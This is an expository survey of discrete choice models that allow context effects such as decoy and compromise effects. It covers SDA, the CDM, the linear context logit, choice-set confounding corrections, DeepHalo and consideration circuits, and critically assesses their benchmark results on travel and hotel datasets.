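The model first gives each option x several scores, F₁(x) to F_ℓ(x), that ignore the menu. For a flight, one score might track cheapness and another speed, although the network learns its scores from data and they need not have such a clear meaning. Adding them up with fixed weights would only produce another fixed utility, which satisfies IIA. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore let the menu A enter in two places:

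g(x, A) = Σ wᵢ(A) · μ(Fᵢ(x) − rᵢ(A)), where the sum runs over the ℓ scores.

The model measures score i on this menu against a reference point, rᵢ(A), and gives that score a weight, wᵢ(A). Small Deep Sets networks compute both. The curve μ makes a shortfall from the reference point count for more than an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. The curve equals tanh(z) for gains and c · tanh(z) for losses, where c is greater than 1 and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

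In a made-up example, flight A scores 1 for cheapness and 0 for speed, and flight B scores 0 and 1. The reference point is the menu's average, which is 0.5 on both features, c is 2, and the weights on this menu are 0.6 for cheapness and 0.4 for speed. A is 0.5 above average on cheapness, a gain of tanh(0.5) = 0.46, and 0.5 below average on speed, which c doubles to a loss of 0.92. Its utility is 0.6 × 0.46 − 0.4 × 0.92 = −0.09. The same calculation gives −0.37 for B, so the model predicts A.

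Flight C scores −1 for cheapness and 0.5 for speed, so B beats it on both. Adding C lowers average cheapness to 0 and leaves average speed at 0.5. We assume the weights also move to 0.5 each.

| Flight | Cheapness minus reference | Speed minus reference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 × 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.92 = −0.08 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −0.5 × 1.52 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.76 |

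With C in the set, B's fare no longer counts as a loss, so the model now predicts B. After a softmax, B's probability rises from 43% to 48%, which violates regularity. The reversal doesn't depend on the change of weights, since B would still beat A by 0.18 to 0.09 with the old weights.

In their experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced the subtraction with an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The fitted networks therefore do not literally measure gains and losses from a reference point.

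### What the model can represent and how much data it needs

With enough sufficiently flexible scores, the model can represent any rule that picks one option from each menu. The proof builds on a 2015 result by the economists Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen. One score accounts for the choices from all the menus that fit a single ranking. The remaining scores are divided into groups of up to five, and each group determines the choices in one region of menus that break the ranking, with almost no effect on choices from other menus. The model can cover more regions if it has more scores, and more kinds of region if the scores are more flexible.

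The experiments used 24 linear scores, enough for four such groups. The proof needs small neural networks instead of linear scores, so the fitted models are less flexible than the theorem allows. The theorem also limits what a good fit can show, because a model that can reproduce every pattern of choice will fit loss-averse people and others equally well.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also bound how much worse the model can do on new menus than on its training data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. It is larger when a small change in the menu can sharply change the weights or reference points. The proofs treat menu-dependent weights and reference points separately, and assume linear scores. They also assume that new menus come from the same source as the training menus, so they don't cover a travel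 site that changes how it selects flights.

### Accuracy on three click logs

The flight data come from Amadeus, a travel technology company, and contain about 34,000 menus with an average of 32 itineraries each. The Expedia data contain 199,000 hotel searches with an average of 25 hotels each. Outbrain recommends articles at the bottom of news pages, and its log has 16.8 million menus with about five articles each. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept only menus on which the user clicked exactly one option. For privacy reasons, the logs contain very little information about users.

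The table shows the percentage of menus on which each model's top prediction was the option clicked. Menus had up to 10 flights, 10 hotels or 12 articles. SVMRank is a linear model with fixed utilities. Mixed logit combines several logit models, each meant to describe a different group of people.

| Model | Flights | Hotels | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | 45.4 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Deep Sets | 40.4 | 29.9 | 37.5 |
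| SVMRank | 40.3 | 31.3 | 37.7 |
| Multinomial logit | 38.4 | 30.1 | 37.7 |
| Mixed logit | 38.0 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| RankNet | 37.4 | 23.8 | 35.3 |
| Random guess | 25.2 | 14.1 | 22.2 |

SDA came first on all three datasets, but its lead was large only on flights. It beat SVMRank by 0.2 points on hotels and the logit by 0.3 points on news. Neither margin is larger than the standard errors of those results. The advantage on flights persisted on menus of up to 50 options, where SDA got 23.2% right, Deep Sets 20.6% and the logit 18.4%.

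Network size may explain part of the gap between SDA and Deep Sets. On the flight data, SDA has about 14,000 parameters and the Deep Sets network about 201,000, and each trial used only 10,000 examples. With millions of examples, the larger network might do as well as SDA.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also removed parts of SDA to see which ones mattered. On menus of up to 20 flights, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 30.6% when the weights no longer depended on the menu, but only to 33.3% without the curve μ. On menus of up to 40 flights, the version without the curve did better than the full model. SDA's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that travellers are loss-averse.

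In another test, Rosenfeld and colleagues removed options that the user had not clicked, one at a time, and counted how often the model's prediction changed. Both the frequency of these changes and the model's accuracy rose as they added scores. But the users never saw the shorter menus, so the test measures how much the model relies on context, not whether the users would have chosen differently.

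### Simpler models for detecting context effects

SDA's predictions don't show which options or features produce a context effect. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proposed a model with parameters that are easier to interpret, the context-dependent random utility model (CDM). The utility of x on menu A is

u(x, A) = Σ p(x, z), where the sum runs over all other options z in A.

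Each number p(x, z) measures how much the presence of z raises or lowers the utility of x. FETA's pair scores play a similar role, but they are computed from the options' features.

The CDM approximates a fully general model. Any menu-dependent utility of an option x can be written as the sum of a term for x alone, a term for each other option on the menu, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. Keeping only the term for x alone gives the logit, and adding the terms for single other options gives the CDM. For ten options, the logit has 9 free parameters, the CDM 89 and the general model 4,097.

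Estimating even 89 parameters requires data from varied menus. If people choose a, b and c from {a, b, c} with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the logit implies that they would choose a eight times out of nine when offered only a and b, while the CDM allows any split between the two. Seshadri and colleagues prove that data from menus of a single size never identify the CDM, but that data covering all menus of two different sizes do, provided that at least one of these sizes is neither two nor the total number of items.

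The logit is a special case of the CDM, so comparing how well the two fit is a statistical test of IIA. Seshadri and colleagues applied it to surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work (5,029 choices) and to the shops (3,157 choices). The test rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷, and the CDM predicted held-out choices better than the logit and the mixed logit.

The CDM also predicted better than the logit and mixed logit on a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A mountain is the odd one out beside two beaches, but not beside a beach and another mountain. This context effect comes from the question people were asked, and it isn't evidence of whether they like mountains or beaches.

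Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, look for effects of features such as price, so their model also applies to options that are not in the training data. In their linear context logit (LCL), the average features of the menu change the weight of each feature:

u(x, A) = (θ + M x̄) · x, where x lists the option's features and x̄ their averages over the menu.

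The list θ holds the basic weights, and each entry of the table M is how much the average of one feature changes the weight of another. In the paper's restaurant example, a diner gives speed and wine a basic weight of 1 each. When the diner chooses among cheap restaurants, with an average price score of −1, the weights become 2 for speed and 0 for wine. Among expensive restaurants, with an average score of 1, they become 0 for speed and 2 for wine.

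In the model fitted to Expedia's hotel data, users who saw more hotels on sale were more willing to pay a high price. Users also chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on the menu had high star ratings. In the sushi survey, people whose menus contained more oily sushi were more averse to oiliness.

Context effects were statistically significant in four of seven datasets on cars, hotels, sushi and voting districts, and in all thirteen datasets from real social networks, where the choice is whom to contact. A significant effect could still be small. Over 276,593 hotel bookings, the LCL reduced the average negative log-likelihood from 3.035 to 3.028.

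### Mixing people with different tastes

A context effect in a click log may not occur in any user's mind, even if every click showed exactly what the user wanted. CDM theory assumes that one person makes all the choices, whereas surveys and click logs combine the choices of thousands of people.

Suppose half of a site's users rank C over A over B, and the other half rank B first. On the menu {A, B}, the first half choose A and the second half choose B. When the site adds C, the first half switch to C, so A's share drops from 50% to 0 while B's stays at 50%. The odds of A to B change from 1:1 to 0:1, which violates IIA, although nobody's preferences have changed. Someone who modeled the users as one person would conclude that C makes A less attractive compared with B.

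The mixed logit allows for such groups without any context effects, so comparing it with a context model should help separate the two explanations. On the click logs, the mixed logit did no better than the plain logit. The plain logit is a special case of the mixed logit, so this may only mean that the mixture was hard to fit. On hotels, Tomlinson and Benson found that the LCL fitted the whole dataset better than a mixed logit, but the mixed logit ranked the booked hotel higher in held-out searches. The booked hotel's average position was 0.320 under the mixed logit and 0.380 under the LCL, on a scale where 0 is the top of the list and 1 the bottom.

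If people with fixed tastes all see the same menus, their average choice probabilities satisfy regularity because each person's do. In practice, different people often see different menus.

### When the menu depends on the person

Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, use the term choice-set confounding for the problem that arises when people differ both in their preferences and in the menus they see. For example, online shops select products that a user is likely to want, and commuters without a car can't choose to drive.

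They illustrate it with people choosing a pet. Cat people choose a dog with probability 1/4 and dog people with probability 3/4, whether or not a fish is available. Three quarters of cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of dog people also see a fish. With 80 cat people and 240 dog people, the expected choices are:

| Menu | Cat people | Dog people | Dogs chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
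| cat, dog | 60 | 60 | 15 + 45 = 60 of 120 (50%) |
| cat, dog, fish | 20 | 180 | 5 + 135 = 140 of 200 (70%) |

The fish appears to raise the dog's share from 50% to 70%, which violates regularity. If everyone saw both menus, the dog's share would be 62.5% on each. A context model would learn the false effect and predict well as long as people were given menus in the same way, but it would fail if everyone were offered fish.

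Tomlinson and colleagues prove that confounding can produce any pattern of choice probabilities. Each menu could be seen by a different group of people, whose fixed utilities give the probabilities observed for that menu. Together, these groups would reproduce the whole pattern, even though none of them responds to context. Records of menus and choices therefore cannot show whether a violation of IIA is a real context effect without information about who is choosing.

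The equations of the two simpler models fit both explanations. If we add "was offered z" to an ordinary logit as a characteristic of the person, the result is the CDM with one extra term per option, and p(x, z) then measures how much people who are offered z tend to like x. Similarly, suppose a recommender picks products close to a user's tastes. The menu's average features are then evidence of those tastes, and under some simplifying assumptions the choices approximately follow an LCL. For example, users who saw many hotels on sale may have been willing to pay more before they saw the menu.

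The San Francisco surveys are a likely case of confounding. Among 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% did. This violates regularity, so differences in taste can't explain it if the menus were unrelated to people's tastes. But the researchers who prepared the data worked out each menu from the respondent's circumstances, including walking, for instance, only if the destination was less than four miles away.

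Adding context effects to a plain logit improved its log-likelihood on the commuting data by 85, a highly significant gain. Once the model included respondents' characteristics, context effects added only 20 (p = 0.08). On the shopping data, including these characteristics cut the gain from 96 to 29 (p = 0.36). These results remove most of the evidence that the earlier test seemed to provide, but they don't rule out a small context effect.

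### Correcting for who sees which menu

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt two corrections from the study of medical treatments, where doctors also don't assign treatments at random. One, inverse probability weighting, divides each choice's weight by the probability that this person would see this menu. In the pet example, among people who saw only a cat and a dog, each cat person counts as 4/3 people and each dog person as 4. The 60 cat people then count as 80 and the 60 dog people as 240, as in the full population, and the dog's share becomes (20 + 180) / 320 = 62.5%.

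The method requires every person to have some chance of seeing every menu, and the analyst to know all the characteristics that link people's tastes to their menus. It recovers the population's average choices, not each person's. Regression, the other correction, puts people's characteristics into the utility function, as in the San Francisco test. It can recover individual choice probabilities only if those characteristics capture everything relevant about people's preferences and the model has the right form.

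In simulations with known preferences, stronger confounding made the uncorrected models more accurate on held-out data from the same source but less accurate on randomly assigned menus. Weighting improved the logit's predictions on the random menus. A context model of the correct form that included people's characteristics did well without weighting.

In Expedia's hotel data, context effects remained significant after regression, but the available characteristics, such as the number of children and the length of the stay, are unlikely to capture what people want from a hotel. Weighting greatly reduced the apparent dislike of high prices and weakened, but did not eliminate, the effects of context on price. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that people pick the cheapest hotel because Expedia already shows them hotels that suit them, and that location and quality would matter more if the hotels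 were shown at random.

Weighting also improved every model's log-likelihood by about 52,000, far more than the differences between models. Tomlinson and colleagues take this as a sign that the corrected choices are closer to rational utility maximisation. But choices from random menus may be easier to predict because the hotels on them differ more. After weighting, the LCL's log-likelihood was still 1,883 higher than that of a logit without context effects, compared with 2,345 higher before. The correction has not been checked, because there are no records of the same users choosing from random menus.

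When an analyst knows nothing about the users, their menus can substitute for that information. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped shoppers in YOOCHOOSE, an online shopping dataset, by the products they had viewed and fitted a separate logit to each group. These logits described purchases better than a mixed logit with the same number of groups, so the products people viewed carried information about their tastes. The method can only make predictions for shoppers already in the data.

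Tomlinson and Benson suggest following up their findings with A/B tests. Assigning menus at random in these tests removes confounding without having to model how people came to see their menus. The sample would still mix people with different tastes, but such a mixture cannot violate regularity. If adding a decoy raises a product's share by more than chance would explain, the menu itself must have changed some people's choices.

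## DeepHalo and consideration circuits: two explanations of the same choices

An experiment with random menus can show that a decoy changed people's choices, but not how. The decoy may have made one option seem better or led people to give another option less thought. Two recent neural networks correspond to these explanations. In DeepHalo, the other options on a menu raise or lower an option's utility. In a consideration circuit, several small logit units each make a provisional choice, and the menu changes how much each one counts. Both can reproduce the same decoy effect exactly, so a good fit does not favour either explanation.

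### Every pattern of choice fits some logit

In 1977 Daniel McFadden and colleagues described the universal logit, in which every option has a separate utility for each menu:

P(x | A) = exp(u(x, A)) / Σ exp(u(y, A)), where the sum runs over all options y in the menu A.

This formula can reproduce any choice probabilities. If u(x, A) is ln P(x | A), the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the denominator is 1 because the probabilities on a menu add up to 1, so the formula returns P(x | A). An option that nobody ever picks would need a utility of minus infinity, but a low enough finite utility brings its probability as close to 0 as required.

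Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Consideration Circuits*, a preprint from October, illustrate the decoy effect with made-up shares for three products:

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 (decoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Price | $100 | $140 | $145 |
| Share without the decoy | 50% | 50% | – |
| Share with the decoy | 35% | 60% | 5% |

On the full menu, the universal logit can give the products utilities of −1.05, −0.51 and −3.00, which are the logarithms of their shares. Because these utilities are just the shares on another scale, they cannot explain why 60% of buyers chose product 2, and they add no evidence that those buyers prefer it. Utilities could be calculated the same way if the buyers had chosen by rolling dice. Seshadri and colleagues therefore call the universal logit a "trivial model".

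A year before that work appeared, McFadden (1976) remarked in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that analysts can use or misuse the logit "without reference to choice theoretic foundations". Used this way, it describes data without explaining them, as a linear regression does. To learn about preferences from menu-dependent utilities, a modeller has to restrict how those utilities can change between menus and have some reason to believe the restriction.

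### How DeepHalo sorts context effects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepHalo*, start from the same decomposition of utility as the CDM, which Richard Batsell and John Polking published in 1985:

u(x, A) = v(x) + Σ v(x; y) + Σ v(x; y, z) + …

The order of a term is the number of other options in it. The base term v(x) has order 0 and a pair term v(x; y) has order 1, so the ordinary logit includes only terms of order 0, and the CDM includes terms up to order 1.

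Each term above the base measures the effect that lower-order terms don't explain. If y alone raises the utility of x by 1, z alone raises it by 2, and the two together raise it by 5, then v(x; y, z) is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. Zhang and colleagues describe the compromise effect as a positive term of this kind, because two extreme options together make the middle one attractive. They describe the decoy effect as a positive pair term for the product that dominates the decoy.

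On a menu of 15 options, each option has 16,384 terms, too many to estimate one by one. DeepHalo calculates their sum in layers. A small network first turns the features of each option x into an embedding z⁰(x). Layer ℓ then computes a summary s of the menu and uses it to update every option:

- sˡ = (1/|A|) Σ wˡ · zˡ⁻¹(y), where the sum runs over all options y in A
- zˡ(x) = zˡ⁻¹(x) + sˡ · φˡ(z⁰(x))

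The weights w and the small network φ are learned. The full model computes several summaries in parallel, each with its own w and φ, and averages the products. The utility of x is a weighted sum of the numbers in z(x) after the last layer.

After one layer, the embedding of x contains pair terms, which are products of a feature of x and a feature of one other option. The next layer's summary averages these updated embeddings, so it contains products for pairs of options, and multiplying it by φ(z⁰(x)) gives terms with x and two others. Since φ takes only the original embedding of x, each layer raises the order by at most one, and a modeller can cap the order by choosing the number of layers. The cap is exact only if all menus have the same size, because dividing by |A| makes the effect of y on x depend on the number of other options, which introduces higher-order terms.

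A variant of DeepHalo squares the embeddings, so the maximum order doubles with each layer after the first. Zhang and colleagues tested it on all 15,504 menus of 15 options from a set of 20, simulating 80 choices per menu from randomly drawn probabilities. With about 200,000 parameters, the typical error in the fitted probabilities fell from 0.043 with three layers to 0.020 with five. Five layers reach order 16, which is enough for a menu of 15, and two more layers only reduced the error to 0.018. A three-layer network with 500,000 parameters still had an error of 0.042, so depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Random probabilities contain no preferences, so the test also shows that DeepHalo can assign context effects to choices made for no reason.

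### One decoy effect, two tables of terms

A constant added to every utility on a menu cancels out, so different sets of terms can give the same choices. The two columns below describe the decoy example. Terms not listed are zero.

| Term | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Base term of product 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base term of product 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Base term of the decoy | −1.946 | −2.485 |
| Effect of the decoy on product 1 | 0 | −0.539 |
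| Effect of the decoy on product 2 | 0.539 | 0 |

On the full menu, the utilities are 0, 0.539 and −1.946 in version A, and −0.539, 0 and −2.485 in version B. Both sets give shares of 35%, 60% and 5%. The two versions also predict the same shares on every smaller menu. For instance, both predict that 87.5% of buyers would choose product 1 if the decoy were the only other option.

In version A, the decoy makes product 2 more attractive and doesn't affect product 1. In version B, it makes product 1 less attractive and doesn't affect product 2. No amount of data on choices among these products can distinguish the two versions. To get from A to B, we subtract 0.539 from the decoy's base term and from its effect on each other product. Every utility then falls by 0.539 on menus with the decoy and stays the same on menus without it. The same procedure works for any option and any number, so there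 are infinitely many versions.

Seshadri and colleagues make the terms unique by requiring certain groups of them to sum to zero. In this example, their rule gives a third version, in which the decoy raises product 2's utility by 0.27 and lowers product 1's by 0.27. The rule is a convention that we cannot justify from buyers' choices. We could use the option of buying nothing as a fixed point, but only if we assume that the decoy does not change how attractive that option is.

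Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choices don't identify the individual terms, although their description of the decoy effect as a positive pair term fits version A and not version B. They recommend reporting a relative context effect instead. For two options x and y and a set T of others, it is

α(x, y; T) = [v(x; T) + v(x; T, y)] − [v(y; T) + v(y; T, x)].

If T is empty, α is the logarithm of the odds of x against y when nothing else is available. If T contains one option, α is the change in the log odds from adding that option to the menu. For product 2 against product 1, the decoy's effect is ln(60/35) − ln(50/50) = 0.539 in both versions. If T contains two options, α is the part of the change that their separate effects do not account for. Calculating α for a set T of n options requires choice probabilities from 2ⁿ menus. Comparing two of eight ways to travel, with the other six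 in T, requires 64 menus.

People with fixed tastes can produce a relative context effect. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepHalo on a made-up market for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up each have 50% when only those two are available. With Pepsi added, the shares are 49% for Pepsi, 1% for Coke and 50% for 7-Up. The log odds of Coke against 7-Up fall from 0 to −3.91, and the fitted model correctly shows that Pepsi hurts Coke relative to 7-Up. But as in the problem of the red and blue buses, buyers with fixed tastes would produce every share in this market if half of them wanted a cola, 98% ranked Pepsi above Coke and 90% ranked 7-Up above Sprite, independently of one another.

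Terms extracted from a network that does not control their order can be misleading in another way. Zhang and colleagues generated data with no terms above order 2, fitted an ordinary neural network and discarded its terms above a chosen order. The network's NLL on the training data was 0.091 with terms up to order 9, 0.764 with terms up to order 2, and 1.643 with terms up to order 3. The network had spread the low-order effects over terms of many orders, which partly cancelled out. DeepHalo capped at order 2 had an NLL of 0.092.

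### Attention between options

*Transformer Choice Net* (Wang, Li and Talluri, 2023) introduced a network of the same name that lets options affect one another through attention, as the Set Transformer does. To update an option x, the network compares a list of numbers computed from x, called a query, with a list computed from each option, called a key. A softmax then turns the results into weights on the options. Suppose a bakery offers two cakes and a lemonade, and comparing the first cake's query with the keys gives 0 for each cake and 2 for the lemonade. The lemonade then gets 79% of the weight in the first cake's update.

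The same network can predict a basket of items, one at a time. It takes as input the original menu and the items not yet bought, so it can learn that someone who already has a coffee is unlikely to add another. If the data don't show the order a customer picked items in, Wang and colleagues train the network on random orders.

They also prove that the network can represent any choice probabilities, and state that a network with L layers captures interactions of order L. Zhang and colleagues object that attention mixes all orders together. The formula supports this objection, because the softmax denominator includes every option on the menu, so even one layer has no upper limit on the order of interactions. Attention weights are also not a simple measure of influence. In a model trained on bakery purchases, two cakes have very high attention weights on a lemonade. Wang and colleagues find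 this plausible, since a thirsty customer would take the drink, but the weight alone does not show whether the lemonade makes a cake more or less likely to sell.

Wang and colleagues report that their network's predictions are "uniformly superior". On eight datasets of single choices, it had the lowest NLL on four and tied with SDA on the other four. On Expedia bookings, its NLL was 2.314, against 2.328 for SDA and 2.408 for a network with fixed utilities. Its lead over SDA was larger than the variation between random splits of the data only on a private airline dataset. The lead was clearer in predicting all the hotels a user clicked on, where its F1 was 0.424, compared with 0.407 for SDA and 0.361 for FATE-Net.

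Zhang and colleagues compared DeepHalo with these networks on 81,086 trips in London, where people could walk, cycle, drive or take public transport, and on 275,609 Expedia bookings. The table gives the NLL on held-out choices. RUMnet is a neural network version of the mixed logit.

| Model | Can utility depend on the menu? | London trips | Expedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | No | 0.864 | 2.624 |
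| RUMnet | No | 0.683 | 2.578 |
| FATE-Net | Yes | 0.677 | 2.552 |
| Transformer Choice Net | Yes | 0.649 | 2.534 |
| DeepHalo | Yes | 0.643 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo was the most accurate on both datasets. But RUMnet, which does not model context effects, achieved 82% of DeepHalo's improvement over the logit on the London trips and 48% on Expedia. Much of the benefit of these networks therefore comes from using features such as cost and travel time more flexibly.

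The effect of context in the San Francisco surveys may also be smaller than DeepHalo's results suggest. On the commuting data, Zhang and colleagues report an NLL of 0.807 for DeepHalo and 0.948 for the logit, but Xiao and Jia fitted a logit to the same survey and got 0.830. The two papers split the data differently, but that can hardly explain the gap between the logits, since the one fitted by Zhang and colleagues also scored 0.942 on its own training data. Zhang and colleagues probably used a weak version of the logit. Neither test included the respondents' characteristics, and including them had removed most of the apparent context effects in the work of Tomlinson and colleagues.

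On the shopping survey, capping DeepHalo at order 2 raised its training NLL only from 1.5331 to 1.5339. Terms with three or more other options contribute almost nothing to any context effects in these data.

### How a consideration circuit produces the decoy effect

The units in a consideration circuit are ordinary logits with fixed tastes, meaning a fixed weight for each feature. A source unit gives every option on the menu a probability. It also calculates a summary, the average of the options' features weighted by those probabilities. A later unit treats the summaries it receives as options. It applies its own tastes to them, gives each a weight through a softmax, and uses these weights to average the option probabilities from the units that sent them. The last unit's average is the model's prediction.

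With very strong tastes, each source unit selects a single option, and the last unit selects from this shortlist. The circuit then matches an old idea from marketing research that people first narrow a menu to a consideration set and choose from that. With weaker tastes, the shortlist consists of blends of options.

Xiao and Jia fitted the smallest such circuit, with two source units and a final unit, to the decoy example. The percentages are for products 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The summaries follow from the fitted tastes.

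| | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from unit A | 95.8%, 4.2% | 84.7%, 3.7%, 11.6% |
| Summary from unit A | quality 8.04, price $102 | quality 8.09, price $107 |
| Probabilities from unit B | 0.1%, 99.9% | 0.1%, 99.6%, 0.3% |
| Summary from unit B | quality 9.00, price $140 | quality 9.00, price $140 |
| Weights on A and B | 52.1%, 47.9% | 41.3%, 58.7% |
| Final shares | 50%, 50% | 35%, 60%, 5% |

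Unit A puts most of its weight on the cheap product but gives the decoy 11.6%, which raises the price in its summary by $5 and barely changes the quality. The final unit gives lower scores to summaries with higher prices, so its score for A's summary drops from 1.32 to 0.87, while its score for B's stays at about 1.2. Weight therefore moves from A to B, which raises product 2's share to 0.413 × 3.7% + 0.587 × 99.6% = 60%. The units still score products the same way, and the products' features are unchanged.

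This exact fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the circuit has six taste parameters and the example has only three independent shares. The fitted tastes are also strange. Unit A has a negative weight on quality, so it would favour the worse of two products at the same price, and few shoppers draw up a shortlist that way. The names "consideration" and "attention" describe the calculation and may not describe what buyers do.

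### What a third stage adds

Xiao and Jia use an extreme version of the compromise effect to study how many stages a circuit needs. Option 3 must lose to option 1 and to option 2 when paired with either one alone, but win when all three are available.

A model with fixed utilities and random noise cannot do this. By regularity, option 3 can be no more likely to win on the full menu than against option 1 alone. If the model gives option 3 a small probability ε against option 1, it gives it at most ε on the full menu, where the probability should be close to 1. So the error is at least 1/2 on at least one menu. For the plain logit, the smallest possible error is 0.59.

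Two stages are not enough either, if every unit picks outright and the final unit compares only the nominated options. For option 3 to win on the full menu, some source unit must nominate it there, and that unit will also nominate it on the two small menus. To get the small menus right, the final unit must therefore prefer both option 1 and option 2 to option 3. It will then pick option 3 on the full menu only if every source unit nominates option 3. But those units would all nominate option 3 on the small menus too, so it would wrongly win there.

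Three stages and five units are enough. In the circuit below, P, Q and R are source units, M chooses between the nominations of P and Q, and the final unit chooses between the nominations of M and R.

| Unit | Ranking | Menu {1, 3} | Menu {2, 3} | Menu {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Final unit | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

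The five units use five different rankings, and the circuit does not mark any of them as the person's preference. The final unit ranks option 3 above option 1, but the circuit picks option 1 when those are the only two available.

Units that blend options can solve the task in two stages by using tiny changes in the summaries between menus. Xiao and Jia prove that this requires very large taste weights. To reduce the error to ε, the largest set of weights in a two-stage circuit must grow in proportion to ln(1/ε)/ε, while in a three-stage circuit it need only grow in proportion to ln(1/ε). For an error of 1%, these expressions equal about 461 and 4.6. The result holds however many units the two-stage circuit has.

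Circuits with three stages can approximate any rule that picks one option from each of a finite list of menus, if the features meet two conditions. No two menus with several options may differ only by adding the same amounts to every option's features, and no option may be a blend of others on its menu. The second condition excludes a typical compromise effect. Suppose three products have qualities of 50, 70 and 90 and cost 20, 30 and 40. The middle product is the exact average of the other two, so any source unit gives it the average of their scores and a probability of at most one third. Later units can only average these probabilities, so the circuit can never give the middle product a share of 48%, however many stages it has. A network that transforms the features first can remove this limit.

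### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If the decoy makes buyers value product 2 more, we can say which product they prefer only for a given menu. If it changes only which products they consider, they may rank products 1 and 2 the same way with or without the decoy.

More records of choices can rule out particular fitted models. If shoppers could buy only product 1 or the decoy, the two tables of terms above predict that 87.5% would choose product 1, while the fitted circuit's tastes imply 84%. Between product 2 and the decoy, the tables predict 92% for product 2, and the circuit's tastes imply 96%. An experiment with these menus might refute one set of predictions but not the explanation behind it, since further pair terms can match any shares for three products, including the circuit's. In general, taking the logarithm of a circuit's probabilities turns it into a universal logit.

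Researchers therefore need other evidence or stronger assumptions. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) describes earlier work that used eye-tracking to observe attention, assumed that advertisements affect what people consider but not what they prefer, or restricted how demand can respond to changes. Its own method uses only choices, but its estimates assume a particular rule for attention and a formula for people's attitude to risk.

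*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) proves that choices can identify both preferences and consideration, even if the two are related, as when more cautious people pay less attention to risky options. But it fixes the form of the utility function, leaving one number to estimate for each person. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) studies a model defined entirely by how often people consider each set of options, with no particular rule for the final choice. Choice probabilities fully identify this model, but only if the model is correct, and its restrictions keep it from representing every way products take sales from one another.

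Sometimes a single model supports both descriptions. In *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023), some people use one utility function in one situation and a different one in another. The same model can also describe a change in how many people use each function. Choices may therefore identify every parameter without showing whether individuals switched functions or the mixture changed.

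For the decoy, a more direct test would make participants examine every product before choosing, for instance by asking them to report each one's price and quality. If the decoy still raised product 2's share from 50% to 60%, the reason could not be that participants had overlooked some products. If the effect disappeared, that would support the attention explanation, although examining the products carefully might also change how much people like them. Eye-tracking has a similar weakness, since people may look longer at something because they already like it.

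### Predicting later choices

Xiao and Jia compared circuits of 15 and 63 units, each with fewer than 600 parameters, with other models on four travel surveys. A circuit had the lowest NLL on all four. On the San Francisco surveys, its lead over a compressed version of the CDM was 0.0004 or less, too small to matter. On Swissmetro and ModeCanada, which include data on travel times and costs, the 63-unit circuit led by 0.025.

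For hotels, every model was trained on earlier searches and tested on later ones. The Expedia experiment used 60,000 searches for training and validation and 20,000 for testing. The Trivago data, from another hotel site, cover 81,519 sessions over six days in November 2018. DeepMNL is a neural network with fixed utilities, and the latent-class logit combines eight logits for different groups of users. The table gives the average NLL on the later searches.

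| Model | Parameters | Expedia | Trivago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 8 | 2.657 | 2.640 |
| Latent-class logit | 64 | 2.615 | 2.463 |
| DeepMNL | 4,737 | 3.080 | 2.475 |
| RUMnet | 4,510 | 2.667 | 2.444 |
| Deep Sets | 3,681 | 2.911 | 2.418 |
| DeepHalo | 201,097 | 2.959 | 2.414 |
| Transformer Choice Net | 20,001 (Expedia), 37,217 (Trivago) | 2.691 | 2.410 |
| Circuit with 63 units | 503 | 2.598 | 2.433 |

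On Trivago, Transformer Choice Net beat the circuit by 0.023 with 74 times as many parameters. On Expedia, every deep network did worse on average than a plain logit. Only the circuits beat both kinds of logit on both sites. The typical probability given to the hotel that the user booked was 7.4% for the circuit, 7.0% for the logit and 5.2% for DeepHalo.

Expedia's menus changed more over time than Trivago's. Xiao and Jia trained a classifier to tell earlier searches from later ones, and its AUC was 0.84 on Expedia and 0.56 on Trivago (guessing would give 0.5). The number of parameters does not explain the results. Versions of DeepHalo and Transformer Choice Net with about 1,600 parameters did worse than the logit, while circuits with up to 44,167 parameters did as well as small ones.

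Xiao and Jia also combined the two approaches, using DeepHalo to transform the hotels' features and a circuit to make the final prediction. This improved DeepHalo's NLL on Expedia from 2.827 to 2.635 when they retrained both versions with more random starts. The circuit was still more accurate when it used the original features without DeepHalo.

It is less certain that the change over time caused the failures. Xiao and Jia did not repeat the Expedia test with a random split, which would have shown how the same networks perform without that change. DeepHalo's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so different training settings might have helped. RUMnet trailed the logit by 0.009, which was well within its own variation.

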